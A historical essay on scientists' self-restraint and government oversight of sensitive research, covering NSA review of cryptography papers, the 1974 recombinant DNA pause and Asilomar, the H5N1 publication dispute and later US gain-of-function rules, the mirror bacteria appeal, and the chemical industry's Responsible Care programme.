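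There is a stronger case that the scheme built trust. Authors got a named procedure and a way to appeal in place of anonymous warnings and unexplained orders. The agency saw new work early and had to consider whether its objections would persuade anyone. At the 1981 workshop, an NSA official, Melville Klein, sat on a public panel about national and commercial security, moderated by Diffie. Four years earlier, relations between the agency and cryptographers had been marked largely by suspicion. The review lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

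### Inman's call to other fields

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, proposed something similar for other sciences. He told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that reviewers should consider possible harm to the nation before research began and again before publication. He mentioned computing, lasers and crop forecasts, and warned that scientists who did not cooperate might face a public backlash and harsher laws.

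Wallerstein gives good reasons to doubt that the model would work in other fields. Cryptography was a tiny field whose members mostly knew one another, and it produced few troublesome papers. The NSA used cryptography every day, so it understood the subject as well as the authors did. No agency had comparable knowledge of all the areas Inman wanted to cover. A reviewer who can't judge a paper will tend either to approve it without much thought or to object just in case.

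The National Academy of Sciences took up the question that year. Disputes over prepublication review, foreign visitors and open meetings had helped prompt its study, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The panel, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology. But it found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of this.

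The Corson report recommended leaving most university research unrestricted, on the view that the country gained more security from staying ahead than from secrecy. It made an exception for a narrow grey area of sensitive work with near-term military uses. A government sponsor could ask to see manuscripts on such work when authors sent them to a journal, but the university would keep the right to publish.

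In September 1985 President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security required control over federally funded research of this kind, the government was to classify it. This protected academics, since an official who wanted silence would have to justify classification instead of relying on hints about grants. But the directive exempted restrictions already in statute, which left the export laws in place, and it did not cover research that companies paid for themselves.

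### Merkle's paper of 1989

Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood silently on the stage in 1977, was working for Xerox in California by 1989. He had written a paper on encryption functions designed to run quickly as ordinary software. The federal Data Encryption Standard used a key of only 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and Merkle thought the standard would at least need revision. The NSA had reason to be sensitive about this, because in the 1970s it had pressed IBM, the standard's designer, for a 48-bit key, which would have been 256 times quicker to find by trying every possibility.

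Xerox let the NSA see Merkle's paper and agreed not to publish it after the agency objected. As a large firm with government customers, Xerox had more to lose from a quarrel than a tenured professor did, so its choice was less free than the Study Group had intended.

By then copies had gone to outside reviewers, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and advocate of public cryptography. He posted the paper to an internet discussion group, where readers in many countries could copy it within hours. The government did not prosecute him, and Merkle published a version of the work the following year.

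The scheme had no way to restrain Gilmore, who was neither the author nor the publisher and had promised nothing. Simultaneous review had made the arrangement tolerable to academics, but it also meant that many people could have copies of a paper before the agency objected. Davida's point about theory and applications also mattered, because a competent programmer could turn Merkle's description into a working encryption program.

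The government could still restrict the export of encryption products, and these restrictions affected companies much more than requests to withhold papers did. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA itself came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the computer industry saw the change as a victory.

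## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974–1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. A bacterium given this DNA copies it each time it divides, so scientists can produce enough of a gene to study or use the bacterium to make a product such as insulin. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some of this work because an engineered microbe might escape and spread disease. They cited safety, not national security, and no government had asked them to do it.

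### The letter of July 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of her instructors telephoned Berg to object that the bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the part of the experiment that involved bacteria, before he asked others to hold back their own work.

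By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco had found a much easier way to splice genes into bacteria. Biologists who heard about this at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. His committee published its answer as a letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974).

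The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself independently. Because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, the committee also urged scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but it did not ask them to stop such work.

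Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would delay some worthwhile research. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the work, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The proposed meeting gave everyone a rough idea of when the pause might end, which the physicists' failed pact of 1939 had not done.

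### How far scientists observed the pause

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, reports only that there were no known violations. His wording is safer because nobody inspected laboratories.

There is some direct evidence of restraint. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama promised to stop experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Others resented the request. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was angry partly because the version of the letter in Nature had dropped a word and so appeared to ban research he had done for years. He wished the Americans had presented their statement "less pompously", according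 to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

The pause was easier to keep than the physicists' pact because it covered a small part of the field and lasted seven months. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most obvious head start, both signed the letter. The pause delayed experiments rather than papers, so nobody had to withhold a finished discovery while a rival published. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers who will hold position for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines.

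### The Asilomar conference

The promised meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, some 90 of them American and 60 from 12 other countries, including five from the Soviet Union. Berg chose the final list, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended.

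The participants disagreed sharply. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter in July but now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third evening, a law professor explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their rules. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to finish the rules themselves. No official had threatened them, but the prospect of outside regulation influenced them much as a threat would have.

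The organisers worked through the night on a statement. The next morning a large majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards, and shortly after noon only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole. Cohen, who was one of them, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. His complaint was fair, because the statement had been amended that morning.

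The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of risk, each with matching precautions. These ranged from the ordinary hygiene of a clinical laboratory to working behind airlocks and showering before leaving. Researchers doing riskier work also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, and better biological barriers of this kind could justify looser physical ones. The participants wanted to defer a few experiments altogether, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

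Within a day of the conference, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The NIH issued fuller guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

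The guidelines were more binding than a request, because the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. They also included a procedure for amending them. The rules were first relaxed substantially at the end of 1978, according to Fredrickson, who had been the NIH's director and so had a stake in how historians judged them. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes the easing to growing laboratory experience and to the fact that the feared dangers had not appeared.

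### What the focus on safety made easier

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

With those subjects excluded, scientists could discuss the remaining danger openly, foreign scientists could take part, and journalists could listen. Nobody at Asilomar needed a security clearance to judge whether a laboratory bacterium could survive in the gut, whereas the National Security Agency later asked cryptographers to take the risks of their work on faith. The participants could also expect new evidence to settle some of their disputes. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, scientists concluded that there was no serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* becoming a dangerous pathogen. Cook-Deegan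 contrasts the recombinant DNA debate with American disputes over fetal research, which rested on moral beliefs that no experiment could test.

The focus on safety also gave researchers a personal reason to comply, since an escaped microbe would infect them and their staff first. And it kept the decision with scientists and their funding agency. If the organisers had presented gene splicing as a potential weapon, defence officials would have had a much stronger claim to decide who could do the research and publish the results.

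### What it left out

Containment protects people from accidents, but it does not stop someone who wants to make a dangerous microbe, as the Soviet government was by then trying to do. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the Soviet government decided to build a large weapons programme around new biotechnologies, including recombinant DNA, at about the time President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

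Some of the Soviet scientists at Asilomar were involved in the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025). At the end of the conference, a spokesman for the Soviet group said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Much of what outsiders now know about the programme comes from people who had worked in it. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme, interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

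The secret Soviet programme limits what anyone can claim about worldwide compliance. Scientists who kept the pause could not find out whether a Soviet weapons laboratory was doing the experiments they had deferred. That would have made a pact against weapons unworkable, but the pause was meant mainly to prevent accidents, and a careful laboratory in California was still less likely to cause one whatever happened in Russia.

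A discussion of weapons at Asilomar would probably not have exposed the Soviet programme, since the Soviet delegates would almost certainly not have disclosed it. Many participants may have thought that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already dealt with the threat of biological weapons. But a discussion might have led some of them to ask how anyone would detect a government that broke the convention, and what new weapons such a government could make with gene splicing.

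### The known breaches

The best-known breach was of the 1976 guidelines, not the voluntary pause. In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee approved a new plasmid, a small ring of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into bacteria, but the NIH's director still had to certify it before anyone could use it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been at UCSF for only six months, apparently did not understand the difference between approval and certification, and he used the plasmid to copy the rat gene for insulin before it was certified. A colleague made the same mistake with another gene.

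The laboratory learned of the error on 4 February, but the work continued into March. William Rutter, the head of the department, then spoke to the NIH's deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He repeated the experiment with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. UCSF announced the success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach. The public heard about the breach only when Science reported it on 30 September. Senators held hearings in November, and UCSF and the NIH investigated but took no further action.

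The mistake endangered nobody. Cook-Deegan judges the uncertified plasmid safer than its replacement, and the NIH did certify it that July. The way the laboratory and the NIH handled the breach is more troubling. Nearly two decades later, a federal judge in a patent case relied on facts that both investigations had missed. Yi also reports that the researchers finished the published experiment only three weeks after the replacement plasmid was certified, which raised a suspicion that they had not done it as they described.

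The rules put labs that followed them honestly at a disadvantage. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer to do similar experiments, and that scientists were asking how UCSF had worked so fast under the same guidelines.

The other cases turned out differently. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly called the dangers imaginary, was investigated because the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH suspended his funding for recombinant DNA work for five months, but investigators found that he had followed the safety rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles deliberately broke the guidelines by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He also broke the rules on human subjects, a violation Cook-Deegan considers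 much more serious. Cline resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the report on his conduct to certain new applications.

### How the guidelines reached companies

The NIH could punish a university scientist by withholding a grant, but it had no such power over a company that paid for its own research. Critics pointed out this gap at a public hearing on the draft guidelines. The gap became more important in April 1976, when Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded the biotechnology company Genentech to make commercial use of gene splicing.

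According to Cook-Deegan, privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily. He gives no count, so it is hard to know how consistently they did so. He says researchers across the field complied first because they had real concerns about the hazards, and then because they understood that a breach could turn the public against the research.

Companies also had reason to fear a law. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting about banning all recombinant DNA research in the city, including at Harvard and MIT. The city imposed a temporary halt, and several other local governments did the same. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over a few years, but the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Congress was too divided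 to pass any of them. Still, in early 1977 most people involved expected some law, and a company that visibly ignored the guidelines would have strengthened the case for a strict one.

Patents also gave universities a possible way to enforce safety rules. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter asking others to wait, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. When scientists challenged Cohen about it in 1976, he replied that Stanford intended to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines. A patent holder can impose such a condition even on a company that receives no money from a funding agency. Yet Yi finds little evidence that patents controlled the use of the technology effectively, and Stanford's licensing manager had conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' responsible conduct.

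### Did scientists define the problem to suit themselves?

Critics argue that the organisers kept the subject narrow so that scientists could govern themselves. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright calls Asilomar "an inherently political event". In her view, it served to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so Berg had to exclude questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Another historian, Charles Weiner, wrote that the participants dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering, according to GMWatch (2025), a group critical of the technology.

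The invitations support this criticism. A working group chairman consulted Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, about the risks, and Signer proposed a discussion of eugenics and of who should control the direction of research. He was not invited. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field on their own, but the participants never formally discussed it.

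The patent application makes the narrow agenda look worse. Berg learned of it a few weeks before the conference and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it. Cobb thinks wider knowledge of the patent would have made self-regulation look like a way of getting rich. Participants deciding how far to trust their colleagues' judgement of the risks had good reason to want to know about it.

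The defence of discussing safety first is that scientists could answer a narrow question. Molecular biologists knew something about containment and could agree on it in four days, whereas they had no special authority on eugenics or war. Their agreement also did not end the debate, since city councils, Congress and the courts all took up the subject afterwards. The NIH's committee met in public and came to include experts in law, ethics and consumer advocacy. These are good reasons for starting with safety but weaker ones for leaving out the public, because people who lived near the laboratories also had an interest in containment and had no say until scientists had drafted the rules.

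The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried the opposite approach. About 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar, a fifth of them younger researchers. The participants included social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities. They discussed biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement. Even so, an open statement in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose.

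The participants published 27 "entreaties" rather than one shared conclusion, and each entreaty needed the support of only about 30 people. Some were specific, such as those on banning biological weapons and on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Two others only set out the arguments on each side of the debate over using genetic engineering in conservation. Cobb, who took part, noticed that there was no debate on human genetic engineering and little on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

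One man interviewed for Michigan Public (2025) had come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones with a say in how science advances. He also found it hard to imagine another meeting like the one in 1975, because the tools had become so cheap and widespread. Those two views conflict in practice, since a pause that needs the consent of many more people is harder to arrange quickly.

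## Influenza research and later biosecurity pauses, 2003–2026

At Asilomar in 1975, biologists discussed accidents but left weapons off the agenda. By 2003, journal editors were worried that a published paper might help a terrorist make a weapon. Over the next two decades, the main decisions about holding back risky biology research passed from editors and researchers to the government agencies that fund the work.

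### The editors' statement of 2003

In 2003 more than 20 publishers of leading journals, including Science and Nature, promised to reject material that could help bioterrorists. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) says that if an editor expects a paper to do more harm than good, it "should be modified, or not be published". Hagmann's *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* reports that some people saw the promise as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed American regulation.

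Editors rarely used this power. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life science journals, 155 of which replied. Only 7.7 percent of those had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 percent, about nine journals, had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts but had never heard the term.

Journals hardly ever reject a paper on safety or security grounds, according to *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the best-known disputes, including those over the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox, and reports that the reviewers eventually favoured publication. Editors usually asked the authors for more detail about their precautions and often printed an editorial on the value of the work.

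This record does not prove that the editors were careless. Dangerous papers may be rare, and nobody counts the ones that authors decide not to submit. But an editor who has never heard of dual-use research is unlikely to recognise it. Editors also see work only after it is done, when refusing to publish it cannot prevent a laboratory accident. Three British research funders began to check earlier, adopting procedures in 2005 for reviewing grant applications that posed a risk of misuse. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes, however, that funders and others said little in public about how such assessments worked.

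### The request to withhold two papers

The first serious test concerned H5N1 bird flu. In the early 2000s the virus killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that two laboratories wanted to identify genetic changes linked to spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. The two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both made viruses that spread more easily among mammals than natural H5N1 does. Such experiments are gain-of-function research, meaning they give an infectious agent new or stronger properties.

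Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka had sent his to Nature. The editors of both journals asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government, to review the papers.

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that both papers should be published only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse. It was also concerned, though less so at first, that other laboratories might have accidents while repeating the work.

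The board could only advise. Collins (2012) states in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the research in both papers, so American officials were asking scientists to withhold results that the government had paid for. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* finds no precedent for withholding a publicly funded project's results on these grounds after their submission to a journal.

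According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chairman did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need to know them. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified and send them the withheld details. However, *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that President Reagan's 1985 directive allowed only open publication or classification, and classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in ordinary, unclassified laboratories. The directive therefore ruled out the compromise the board wanted, unless the government invoked export controls.

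### The researchers' pause

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in part of their research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* quotes the terms. The signatories would not do research that produced H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets, which laboratories use as a stand-in for people. They defended their work as safe and important, and said they wanted time to solve the problems it raised.

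Like the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, this one covered new experiments rather than finished discoveries, which made it easier to accept. A signatory who broke it would also have had trouble publishing the result without revealing the breach. The pause did not bind laboratories whose members had not signed.

The pause was planned for sixty days but lasted a year. The signatories extended it by almost eight months, and then three of the leading researchers called for work to resume. They said the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries" and were nearly met in others. In January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more declared the pause over. The people judging whether it was safe to resume therefore included those with the most to gain from resuming, although by then governments had also had a year to write rules.

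### The board's reversal and the Dutch licence

The request to withhold details lasted only a few months. On 29 and 30 March 2012 the NSABB met to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

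The US government had just introduced a policy requiring its agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board announced its decision the following day. The board said it strongly supported open communication unless the information posed significant and immediate risks. That test is hard to meet when any misuse might be years away. A third of those who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed publication.

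Fouchier also needed his own government's consent. The American debate had surprised Dutch officials, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. They saw an export licence as the only tool they had, reasoning that sending the paper to a foreign journal exported sensitive technology. Fouchier at first refused to apply for one, saying "we are convinced we do not need one" in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

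Fouchier then applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it on 27 April 2012. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) says he might otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine. Kawaoka's paper appeared in Nature in early May. Fouchier's came out later in Science, and *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017) attributes the extra delay to the Dutch government's position.

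Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether the government could require a licence. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that similar Dutch studies would therefore need permits too. An appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015, reasoning that the lower court should never have taken up the case because Fouchier had applied for the licence and received it. His compliance thus made it harder to find out whether the government had the right to require one.

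### From researchers to funders

In 2014 the US government paused its funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. Unlike the 2012 pause, this one did not depend on researchers' agreement. They could still legally do the work with other money, but laboratories that depended on federal grants had little choice.

The reasons for restraint were changing too. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) observed that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to accidents, and argued that the term "dual use" had failed to clearly identify the research that needed extra scrutiny. Stopping an experiment can prevent an accident, but removing a paragraph from the finished paper can do so only if it discourages others from repeating the work. Concern about accidents therefore gave funders a stronger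 reason to intervene before the research began.

The funding pause ended in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would go through an additional review before the NIH decided whether to fund them. A broader policy followed in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. In June the NIH told grantees that it would end or suspend funding for such projects. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reproduces the NIH's definition, which covered research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

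The order stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. It was much broader than the influenza researchers' pause, which had covered a few kinds of experiment on one virus. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, is treatable, and had played no part in the H5N1 dispute.

### The rules in late 2026

The replacement policy came more than a year after the order. It is dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026), and the NIH announced it eight days later. It replaces the main policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and covers any harmful biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of agents.

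The policy bans federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, a single federal body must review it first. That body must include scientists, ethicists, and experts in law enforcement and national security. Intelligence agencies can also give it information. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

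NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects on hold until the agency issued its own requirements. The policy set deadlines of mid-October for the review body and mid-November for detailed guidance, but NIH does not appear to have lifted the suspension by early December. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH has also drafted a general biosafety policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar, and took comments on it until 19 October (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026).

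Privately funded research remains legal, and the government concedes that it would need a new statute to stop it. But a university that receives any federal money for life sciences must look for such work in all its laboratories and report it to its main federal funder every year. The policy "strongly" encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failure to do so may affect their chances of future grants and contracts. This threat is weak for institutions that never intend to seek federal money.

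Federal agencies also may not fund life sciences research in countries that the government lists as a concern, or research abroad by institutions and individuals on its lists. Before funding research in other countries, they must check that local oversight meets American standards. The government can encourage other countries to stop dangerous experiments, but its funding ban does not apply to foreign laboratories that use foreign money.

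The policy leaves publication much as it was in 2003. Editors "could consider" stricter review for worrying manuscripts but are not obliged to refuse any. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a listed foreign entity, although the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology with artificial intelligence.

### Too weak or too broad

Some critics thought the government was doing too little. Reason (2025) reported in September that officials had missed the deadlines in Trump's order and that the NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had briefly advised the agency, called the delay "very disappointing". The July 2026 policy addressed the complaint about deadlines but left privately funded work largely alone. It also relies on scientists to classify their own proposals,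 although the review body may audit up to a quarter of those declared harmless.

Microbiologists made the opposite complaint. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would hinder the country's response to infectious disease. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believed the policy would discourage infectious disease research generally, according to 虎嗅网. The suspension had already affected antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen.

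The policy does not, by its terms, prohibit the development of essential medical products. This protects vaccines already in development better than it protects the basic research behind future ones. For example, a laboratory studying whether a virus could escape a vaccine may want to test changes that help it do so, which is one of the seven outcomes. Surveillance raises the same difficulty, since the H5N1 researchers had created more transmissible viruses to learn what to look for. The main dispute is whether scientists could get this knowledge by safer means, and the answer probably differs by pathogen.

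Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thought the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other supporters of regulation also worry about its vague wording. One of the policy's examples of a serious consequence is a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but a scientist planning a study often cannot say whether it could cause one. With five years of funding at stake, a university may drop harmless projects out of caution or confidently declare a dangerous one safe.

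### The appeal against mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an appeal in Science against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but natural life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The scientists argued that nobody should create one, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

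Nobody could yet make mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the capability is at least a decade away and would require large investments. Creating them had nonetheless been a long-term goal for several of the authors, according to JCVI, an American genomics institute. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that some had worked towards it before deciding against it.

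They gave up less than it may seem, because the main practical benefit of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, and chemists can already produce such molecules without a living cell. Some of these molecules could make longer-lasting drugs. No laboratory gave up an imminent success by stopping. The appeal also came before any government or company had built a programme around the idea, whereas the influenza researchers in 2012 already had viruses, grants and papers to defend.

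The expense also makes holdouts easier to deter. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman estimate in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025) that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the timetable. Few funders could pay that much, so an agreement among the largest would cover most of the risk for now. Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible to join, because a researcher whom one funder turns down may go to another.

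By 2026 the appeal had produced several formal commitments. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported in July that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. Several American funders have said they will not support work toward creating one. The US federal policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it can no longer receive federal money. No government had passed a law against it, according to 虎嗅网.

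It is too early to call this a success, because scientists cannot yet develop mirror life and their restraint has not been tested. Ireland quotes the United Nations scientific advisory board as saying in March 2026 that the ability to do so "is growing". Some of the scientists behind the appeal wrote for Think Global Health that self-restraint would not be enough, because once the technology became feasible it would be hard to stop a determined person from using it.

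Experts also disagree about the danger. A German government advisory committee on biological safety supported the appeal's main findings. But an immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) thought the analysis had neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the range of drugs that might work. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records a September 2025 workshop, lists similar doubts. One participant said significant evidence was lacking, and another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. The nonprofit that some of the appeal's authors founded had asked for the workshop, so they were at least inviting criticism before any rules existed.

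The harder choice is how far short of a living organism to stop. Some scientists would forbid making the mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in a cell. Others point out that large technical obstacles would remain after that step. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva science diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued in its *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping global rules. A narrow line would protect useful work on mirror molecules but leave less time to react if someone crossed it. An earlier line would mean asking scientists to abandon their current research, and Cuéllar and colleagues expect some to defend that research out of self-interest.

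## Voluntary security programmes among chemical and DNA synthesis companies

Chemical manufacturers and DNA synthesis companies have both tried to restrain themselves, even though a company that turns away a customer loses money and the customer may go to a competitor. Scientists who pause an experiment instead lose time and perhaps the credit for a discovery. The chemical industry first addressed pollution and accidents and turned to security after the attacks of September 2001, whereas DNA synthesis companies worried about weapons from the start.

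### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In American polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

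The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and antitrust law limited the other penalties it could impose.

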